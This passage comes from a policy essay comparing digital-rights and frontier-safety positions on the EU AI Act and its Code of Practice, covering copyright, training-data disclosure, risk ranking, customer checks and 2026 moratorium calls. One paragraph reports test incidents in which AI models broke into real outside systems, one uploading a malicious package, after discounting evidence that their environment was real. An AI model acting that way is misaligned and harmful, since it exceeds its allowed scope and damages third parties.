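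The law firm William Fry warns in *EU publishes final draft of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* that unlawful content can still enter a model's training data through such a dataset. It notes that rightsholders can take action even against a developer that has signed the Code.

Creators' organisations wanted much stronger rights. *From bad to worse*, by the picture agencies' association CEPIC, called the third draft a serious regression and demanded enforceable obligations and an effective way to license works. CEPIC feared that creators would lose the ability to seek redress in court. That was an exaggeration, because the draft expressly left copyright law in force, but a photographer who cannot find out whether a developer used her pictures will struggle to bring a case.

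A wider coalition of authors, performers and rightsholders objected to the phrase "reasonable efforts" in the Code's third draft, according to Creatives Unite's *Creators and rights holders do not support third draft*. Slaughter and May's analysis supports part of this objection. The law requires companies that rely on the data-mining exception to respect opt-outs, not just to make their best efforts to do so. A developer could therefore have followed the draft and still infringed copyright.

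COMMUNIA and the creators agreed most on disclosure. The second draft would have required developers to publish a summary of their copyright policy and information on how they respected opt-outs. COMMUNIA called the removal of these requirements a missed opportunity, because a creator who has opted out has no simple way to check whether a developer complied.

### The public summary of training data

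The summary of training data that Article 53 requires is separate from the Code. The Commission published a template for it on 24 July 2025, according to Jones Day's *EU AI Act European Commission Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can refuse to sign the Code, but Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025) explains that the template is mandatory, so it also applies to Meta and xAI.

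Before the Commission settled the template, the AI Office consulted on an outline. Under it, developers would have named the top 10 percent of the internet domains they had used, along with the "main/large" datasets. COMMUNIA reports that civil-society groups and rightsholders wanted complete lists. Developers did not want to name any domains and wanted to decide for themselves which datasets counted as large.

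The threshold matters most to people with small websites. If a developer had collected data from a million domains, the outline would have required it to name 100,000 of them. A newspaper's site would have been much more likely to appear on the list than a photographer's personal site, which would probably have been left out even if the developer had copied every picture on it.

Developers can reasonably argue that their choice of sources is commercially valuable, since a competitor could use a complete list to build a similar dataset. That justifies withholding details such as how much weight a developer gives each source. It is harder to see why this should stop a website's owner from learning that a developer has used her site. With a search tool that checked one address at a time, she could have found out without the developer publishing the whole list.

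The training data template was meant as "a common minimal baseline", according to Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* (2025). The law firm expects rightsholders to study the summaries before deciding whether to sue.

The groups will have to wait for some of the disclosures they wanted. Developers must publish a summary of the training data for models released since 2 August 2025, but they have until 2 August 2027 to do so for models released earlier. In July 2026, the Code's signatories were still discussing with the AI Office what they must tell rightsholders about their crawlers.

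### Personal data in training sets

In its comments on the first draft, CDT Europe raised a different objection to web crawling. It wrote that developers often process personal data without a valid legal basis, and that crawlers can collect sensitive details indiscriminately and without people's knowledge. It added that some regulators had already found that companies' use of such material breached data-protection law.

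The third draft included a documentation form on which developers would describe their methods, "if any", for dealing with personal data in the training set. A developer that had done nothing could have said so and still completed the form correctly. CDT complained that nothing in the draft required developers to use less personal data, which was one reason it wanted privacy on the compulsory list of systemic risks. The GDPR requires companies to limit the personal data they process, but its application to AI models was still under discussion.

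Copyright opt-outs do little for the people described in the data. A woman who wrote about her illness on a forum years ago does not control the forum's instructions to crawlers. Civil-society groups and rightsholders wanted a complete list of domains, which would at least have let her check whether a developer had used that forum, though not whether her own post was in the training data.

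## How did their priorities differ from those of frontier-safety advocates?

Digital-rights groups and frontier-safety advocates wanted much of the same law, including binding duties for developers and outside testing. They disagreed about which harms developers should examine first, how much evidence a harm needs before the rules name it, and what the law should do for people whom AI has harmed. For example, a full list of data sources would matter much more to a woman who once wrote about her illness on a forum than to someone who fears that a model could help build a weapon.

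The Future of Life Institute set out the frontier-safety position on the AI Act in most detail. *AI Act Trilogue* (Brakel and Uuk, July 2023) listed the changes the institute wanted in the final negotiations. That November, the institute defended the Act against the French, German and Italian plan in *Protect the EU AI Act*.

### Where they agreed in 2023

Brakel and Uuk asked lawmakers to delete Article 4c, the Council's clause that let developers avoid their duties by excluding high-risk uses. AlgorithmWatch made the same request two months later. Both thought the clause would leave small companies responsible for models they had not designed. Brakel and Uuk overstated their case when they wrote that the clause would protect developers who were "fully aware" of a significant risk. They had just quoted the condition that a developer could not rely on the clause if it had reason to expect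 misuse.

They also wanted the AI Office to involve civil society in its talks with developers and to give vetted researchers access to advanced models. They modelled this access on the Digital Services Act and cited AlgorithmWatch's guide to that law. AlgorithmWatch later used the same model. Their definition of general-purpose AI did not depend on what the developer intended, and by September AlgorithmWatch also wanted a definition like this.

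In November the Future of Life Institute rejected self-regulation because companies can ignore a voluntary code or follow only the parts they like, reasons that would have been familiar to Keller and Warso of Open Future. The institute added that model cards would change little, because Google researchers had introduced them in 2019 and many developers already used them. A card also relies on the developer's own assessment, and writing down a bias does not remove it.

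The institute gave examples from both camps' concerns. It argued that few other products can give people instructions for making malware or spreading pathogens, and compared rules for developers to gun control, which can reduce deaths regardless of who ends up with the gun. It also argued that biased training data leads to more discriminatory output "irrespective of what product developers do". That claim is too strong, since downstream companies can reduce some of the bias themselves. The gun comparison also fits malware and pathogens better than bias, because an employer that uses a biased program usually doesn't intend harm and may not know it is causing any.

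### Why AlgorithmWatch rejected the pause letter

In the spring of 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of the largest models. AlgorithmWatch refused to support the letter. Its founder, Matthias Spielkamp, said "horror scenarios" drew attention away from harms that lawmakers needed to address immediately. AlgorithmWatch traced these scenarios to longtermism, a school of thought that prioritizes improving the long-term future, and called warnings about the end of humanity "devoid of any foundation".

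It also objected on practical grounds that a pause would not undo the harm existing models were already doing and would help a few companies keep their monopoly on deciding what counts as ethical AI.

The first objection was sound, because a recruitment program built on an existing model would have kept ranking applicants during the pause. The second was weaker, because the Parliament was still working on its position on the AI Act, and a pause would have given lawmakers more time to take such decisions away from the companies.

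The disagreement had little to do with the text of the law. Brakel and Uuk's July paper does not ask for a pause, and AlgorithmWatch could have endorsed several of its recommendations.

### Which harms come first?

The two camps' lists of harms overlapped more than their public arguments suggest. Brakel and Uuk discussed discrimination first, citing research in which language models associated Muslims with violence. They then turned to chemical, biological and cyber weapons, false answers and propaganda. AlgorithmWatch also feared that models would produce cheap disinformation and help malicious actors damage public debate.

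Their priorities differed more clearly in what they wanted tested. Brakel and Uuk asked auditors to look for possible weaponisation, unethical behaviour, dangerous capabilities and systemic risks to society. They did not list discrimination, though an auditor might have included it under unethical behaviour or risks to society. AlgorithmWatch's September brief included non-discrimination, data protection and workers' rights among the subjects every assessment would have to cover.

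A developer following the institute's list would probably have tested whether its model could help someone make a nerve agent, but might not have compared how the model treated two job applicants with different names.

### How much evidence does a risk need?

CDT Europe made the most detailed argument against putting catastrophic risks first, in its comments on the first draft of the Code in late 2024. CDT Europe reasoned as follows:

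1. Article 3(2) of the Act defines risk by how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. A list of risks should take both into account.
2. Developers will concentrate on the risks that the Code names, and they have limited time and money.
3. There was no clear evidence that current or imminent models added much to the danger of cyberattacks or of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, compared with other existing technologies. This added danger is called marginal risk.
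4. "Loss of control" was so vague that developers would not know how to test for it or reduce it.
5. Researchers had already documented bias, breaches of privacy and sexually abusive images.
6. The drafters had therefore put the risks in the wrong order, with "speculative" ones ahead of harms that were already happening.

The fifth step had good evidence, including an audit of racial and gender bias in hiring with GPT and research showing that image models can reproduce pictures from their training data.

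The third step was weaker. CDT Europe relied on a 2024 survey by Sayash Kapoor and others and a 2024 report by a US government agency. Both concerned models with openly available weights, but the Code also covers closed models, which at the time included most of the best ones.

CDT Europe's conclusion doesn't follow from the first step without further assumptions. If a possible disaster is 1,000 times as severe as a harm that is certain to happen, a 1 percent chance of the disaster makes its expected harm 10 times as large, so it should come first. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, its expected harm is a hundredth as large, so the certain harm should come first. Nobody could reliably say which probability was closer for an attack with an engineered virus. The lack of evidence was a reason to doubt the drafters' order, but it did not justify reversing it.

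Brakel and Uuk drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. They pointed out that GPT-3 had learned to do three-digit arithmetic without anyone predicting it, and that chemists had recently adapted a language model to synthesise molecules. They argued that if developers cannot predict a model's abilities, they should have to find out what those are before releasing it. This is a good argument for testing, especially for irreversible harms. But it provides no criterion for when a developer can stop looking, and it could justify adding almost any imaginable danger to the list of risks.

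The second step, about limited resources, is more convincing for small developers than for the companies covered by the Safety and Security chapter. CDT Europe was particularly concerned about small companies and open-source projects, but the chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, and most of them can afford to test for both hacking and bias.

### What has happened since

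Two of the risks that CDT Europe doubted are now much better documented.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

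None of this was a catastrophe, and human error played a large part. But it is hard to keep calling loss of control too vague to test for, because a tester can check whether a model stops when it finds signs that its target is real.

The evidence on hacking is more mixed. CyberScoop reported in November 2026 that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

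Speed and low cost are marginal risks as CDT Europe uses the term, so models now add to the danger. CDT Europe may still have been right about the models of 2024, but the AI Office does not have to review the Code until 2027. A list that covered only those models' proven abilities would have been out of date long before then.

The British findings also support AlgorithmWatch's 2023 claim that an ill-intentioned user can do a lot of harm with an average model. The Code does nothing about open models that fall below the systemic-risk threshold or whose developers have not signed it.

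These events tell us nothing about biological or chemical weapons, so CDT Europe's doubts about those need an answer from other evidence.

Evidence for the harms CDT Europe wanted ranked highest has also grown. The joint letter of March 2025, published by CDT, quotes that year's International AI Safety Report, which lists biased output, privacy violations, non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material among the "already well established" harms. The report also found new evidence of subtler forms of bias. In September 2026 a committee of the British parliament concluded that AI systems "further entrench and compound discrimination", as quoted in Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). The committee was writing about AI systems in general, so its conclusion is weaker evidence about the most advanced models. EU lawmakers considered non-consensual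 intimate images a serious enough problem to ban the tools that make them.

CDT Europe has therefore lost much of its case for ranking cyberattacks and loss of control below other risks, but its case for making developers assess discrimination and privacy is as strong as before. Frontier-safety advocates can say that events justified their early warnings, but those events are not a reason to let developers skip bias tests.

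As far as the public record shows, frontier-safety advocates did not try to make assessing discrimination risks optional. Google and Microsoft asked for that change, and two frontier-safety groups publicly opposed it.

### Checks on customers

The Future of Life Institute's most distinctive proposal was a "know-your-customer" duty, borrowed from finance, where banks have to check who their clients are and what they do. Brakel and Uuk wanted a developer to:

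1. ask each company that builds on its model what it intends to use the model for and how it plans to modify it
2. check regularly whether the company is doing what it declared
3. respond to any risk it finds, by asking the company to change its use of the model, for instance, or by restricting or withdrawing access.

In the recruitment case, the software company would have had to tell the developer that it was building a program to rank job applicants. The developer could no longer have excluded recruitment in its instructions and then claimed not to know that anyone used the model for it. This would have helped address the risks of discrimination as well as weapons.

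In its September brief, AlgorithmWatch relied on customers and the public to report problems to the developer. Brakel and Uuk also wanted these reports, supported by automatic logs, but their plan, unlike AlgorithmWatch's, required the developer to supervise its customers.

AlgorithmWatch worried that large developers can dictate terms to small customers, and having developers check planned modifications could have made this worse. For example, a developer that also sold recruitment software would have learned about a rival's plans and could have cut off the rival's access. Brakel and Uuk anticipated this and proposed that the checks should be proportionate, protect trade secrets and not give developers information that could harm competition. It is hard to see how a developer could check a planned modification without learning something commercially useful.

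They were also inconsistent about how much work the checks would involve. They wrote that large developers could manage the checks easily because these would probably apply only to a select number of customers. In the same passage, they justified the checks by saying that downstream applications would be "innumerable". A developer could examine its largest customers closely, but a small customer is just as able to misuse a model.

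The plan would not have worked for open models, even though the institute's definition of general-purpose AI included open-source software. A volunteer group that publishes a model's weights does not know who downloads them and cannot withdraw access.

CDT Europe raised a related problem with the first draft of the Code, which treated an acceptable-use policy as mandatory for every developer. The Act only requires developers to disclose such a policy if one applies. Most open-source licences do not restrict how people use the software, partly so that developers can combine work published under different licences. CDT Europe wanted the drafters to clarify that open-source developers did not need such a policy.

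Some newer licences forbid harmful uses, and their authors can ask platforms such as Hugging Face to remove models that break the terms. CDT Europe recognised this as a safety benefit but did not say whether it outweighed the loss of openness, a question it thought nobody had properly debated.

Neither Article 53 nor Article 55 requires developers to check their customers.

### Free expression

The digital-rights groups disagreed about free expression with each other as well as with the frontier-safety advocates. CDT Europe feared that developers would block lawful speech and research if the Code defined risks too broadly. For example, the analysis behind a vaccine can look much like the analysis behind a biological weapon. Every political campaign tries to persuade people, and whether a claim counts as disinformation often depends on the politics of the person judging it.

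CDT Europe wanted developers to prefer safeguards that do not depend on what people write, such as behavioural analysis. For example, a developer might investigate an account that sends thousands of nearly identical requests overnight, without judging the opinions in them. This works against mass propaganda but less well against requests for help with weapons, because a single answer could do the damage and only its content makes it dangerous. Behavioural analysis also means monitoring users, which creates a privacy problem.

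Brakel and Uuk worried that biased models would push minority viewpoints out of public debate, but they did not discuss the risk that a developer's safeguards might do the same. They wanted a definition broad enough to cover any system that threatened "our information environment, elections, or global security". AlgorithmWatch's 2023 warning about fake news was closer to their position than to CDT Europe's.

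### Individuals, workers and the environment

The two camps differed most over redress. Under the proposals in AlgorithmWatch's September brief, a rejected job applicant would have had rights against any company in the supply chain. Brakel and Uuk proposed no rights for the applicant. They mentioned redress only once, when they wrote that companies using a faulty model would struggle to get redress from its developer.

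They focused on a different kind of harm. They wanted the Act's definition of significant risk to cover "society as a whole", because some AI systems do more damage in aggregate than to any one person. Their example was Cambridge Analytica, which targeted voters with political messages based on their personal data. Prevention matters far more than a right to sue for harms like these, because a voter who saw a misleading advertisement could hardly prove how it harmed her, and nobody could meaningfully compensate the victims of a successful biological attack.

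But a court can recognise a rejected applicant's loss. The institute's outside audits might have caught the bias before she applied. If they had missed it, she would have had only the rights that other laws gave her.

AlgorithmWatch accused OpenAI and other companies of exploiting people in the global South who label training data. Brakel and Uuk did not mention data labellers or discuss energy use. However, they supported the Parliament's Article 28b, which would have required developers to reduce energy use, and wanted to extend the article to all general-purpose AI systems.

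The Future of Life Institute has since found allies among trade unions. In March 2026 it endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. Other supporters include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which had taken part in drafting the Code. The unions mostly represent people whose jobs AI may change, whereas AlgorithmWatch was concerned with the workers who help build AI, often in countries where American unions have no members.

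### Outside assessment

Both camps wanted outsiders to check developers' work, but the Future of Life Institute wanted those outsiders to have the power to stop a release. The Council had planned to let developers of general-purpose AI assess their own compliance. Brakel and Uuk wanted to give that job to a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to check products before they go on sale. It would examine the developer's documentation and quality management system, and accredited auditors would test the model. The developer would get a certificate only if it showed that it had adequately reduced the risks and disclosed those that remained.

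AlgorithmWatch had asked instead for independent auditors to check the assessments that developers and deployers would publish throughout a system's life.

Certification before release suits dangers that appear as soon as a model is available, such as help with making weapons. AlgorithmWatch's approach is better at finding discrimination that arises from how a particular employer uses a program, which no auditor can see before the program exists. A law could have required both, although that would have been expensive.

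Brakel and Uuk justified the cost by describing the developers as the best-funded companies in the world, which was true of OpenAI and Google but not of EleutherAI. Brakel and Uuk also opposed separate rules for foundation models and other general-purpose systems, because developers might avoid the stricter rules by changing how they sold their models. The concern was reasonable, but their position left no obvious place for lighter duties on small developers.

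Neither proposal made it into the final Act.

CDT Europe did ask for more cooperation on safety testing. The first draft of the Code said that developers should "strive" to make good safety tests and tools accessible to others. CDT Europe wanted a firmer commitment, with the tools published as open source where possible. This would have helped small developers, whichever risks they were testing for.

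### The joint letter of March 2025

The two camps worked together most visibly after the third draft of the Code made assessing discrimination optional. The Future Society and Pour Demain joined CDT Europe, ARTICLE 19 and ECNL in signing the protest letter published by CDT. The Future of Life Institute did not sign it.

The letter was a change of emphasis for CDT Europe. Its signatories wanted fundamental rights and the protection of children to have the same standing as catastrophic risks, but they did not call those risks speculative or ask the drafters to rank them lower. They relied on the International AI Safety Report, which covers both kinds of harm. A joint letter may have required this compromise. It was also a stronger argument, because the drafters could accept it without dropping anything from their list.

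Frontier-safety groups had their own reasons to object. The third draft's limits on what outside assessors had to examine could weaken the assessment of any danger not on the compulsory list. And if the drafters could make one risk optional to get more companies to sign, they could do the same with others.

### Calls for a moratorium in 2026

On 29 September 2026, more than 60 civil-society organisations and experts called for an immediate global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. The signatories included Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press-freedom group, and other members of the free-expression network IFEX. They say they work on issues including digital rights, labour rights, racial justice and the environment.

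They wanted governments to impose the moratorium and begin negotiating a binding international agreement, according to Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026). Their conditions for lifting it combine what the two camps demanded in 2023. Independent assessors would certify models before release, as the Future of Life Institute had proposed, and check them against human-rights as well as safety standards. Companies would have to look for human-rights and environmental harms throughout the supply chain, and their executives could face criminal liability. Governments would ban capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including AI that improves itself faster than people can contain it.

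The signatories mention experts' warnings of an existential threat and list harms AI is already causing, such as fraud, surveillance and the loss of entry-level jobs. In 2023, AlgorithmWatch had treated existential risk as a distraction from these harms.

The call would meet one of AlgorithmWatch's earlier objections, because governments and independent regulators would decide when development could resume. It is less clear whether it would meet the other, which concerned harm from models already in use. The signatories tell companies to stop deploying frontier models, but their demand to governments covers only development, financing and sale. They define frontier AI as advanced or autonomous models that could cause "severe or widespread harm", which might include a popular chatbot with a bias against foreign names. This definition is no more precise than Spain's 2023 definition of high-impact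 models, which AlgorithmWatch rejected as too vague.

The call was global, so it is better evidence of a shift in the wider digital-rights movement than of the current views of the groups that fought over the AI Act. The American group Fight for the Future took a similar position two weeks earlier, after the heads of several AI companies had called for a pause. In *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), the group's director, Evan Greer, said that people should not trust these companies but should believe them about the danger. She wanted strict regulation to address past and future harm.

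Other human-rights advocates put more weight on existing harms and institutions. MAP-AI's *Centering human rights in AI governance*, an open letter published on 2 October, welcomed the growing attention to AI's risks but insisted that it should reinforce, not displace, concern about bias, data workers and the environment. Its supporters, most of them from outside Europe and North America, preferred several overlapping initiatives to a comprehensive treaty with a single global regulator. In Britain, the organisations behind the Open Rights Group letter of late 2026 based their case for an AI law on equality, privacy and the right to a remedy, much as AlgorithmWatch had in 2023.

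*Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compared the MAP-AI letter with three others from the same year, one by employees of leading AI companies and two about independent evaluation. All four asked for independent oversight, but relatively few people had signed more than one. Pielemeier blames poor coordination. He has an interest in that diagnosis because he directs the Global Network Initiative, which helps run MAP-AI and promotes such cooperation. The European groups had already shown in March 2025 that the two camps could cooperate when they objected to the same passage in a document.
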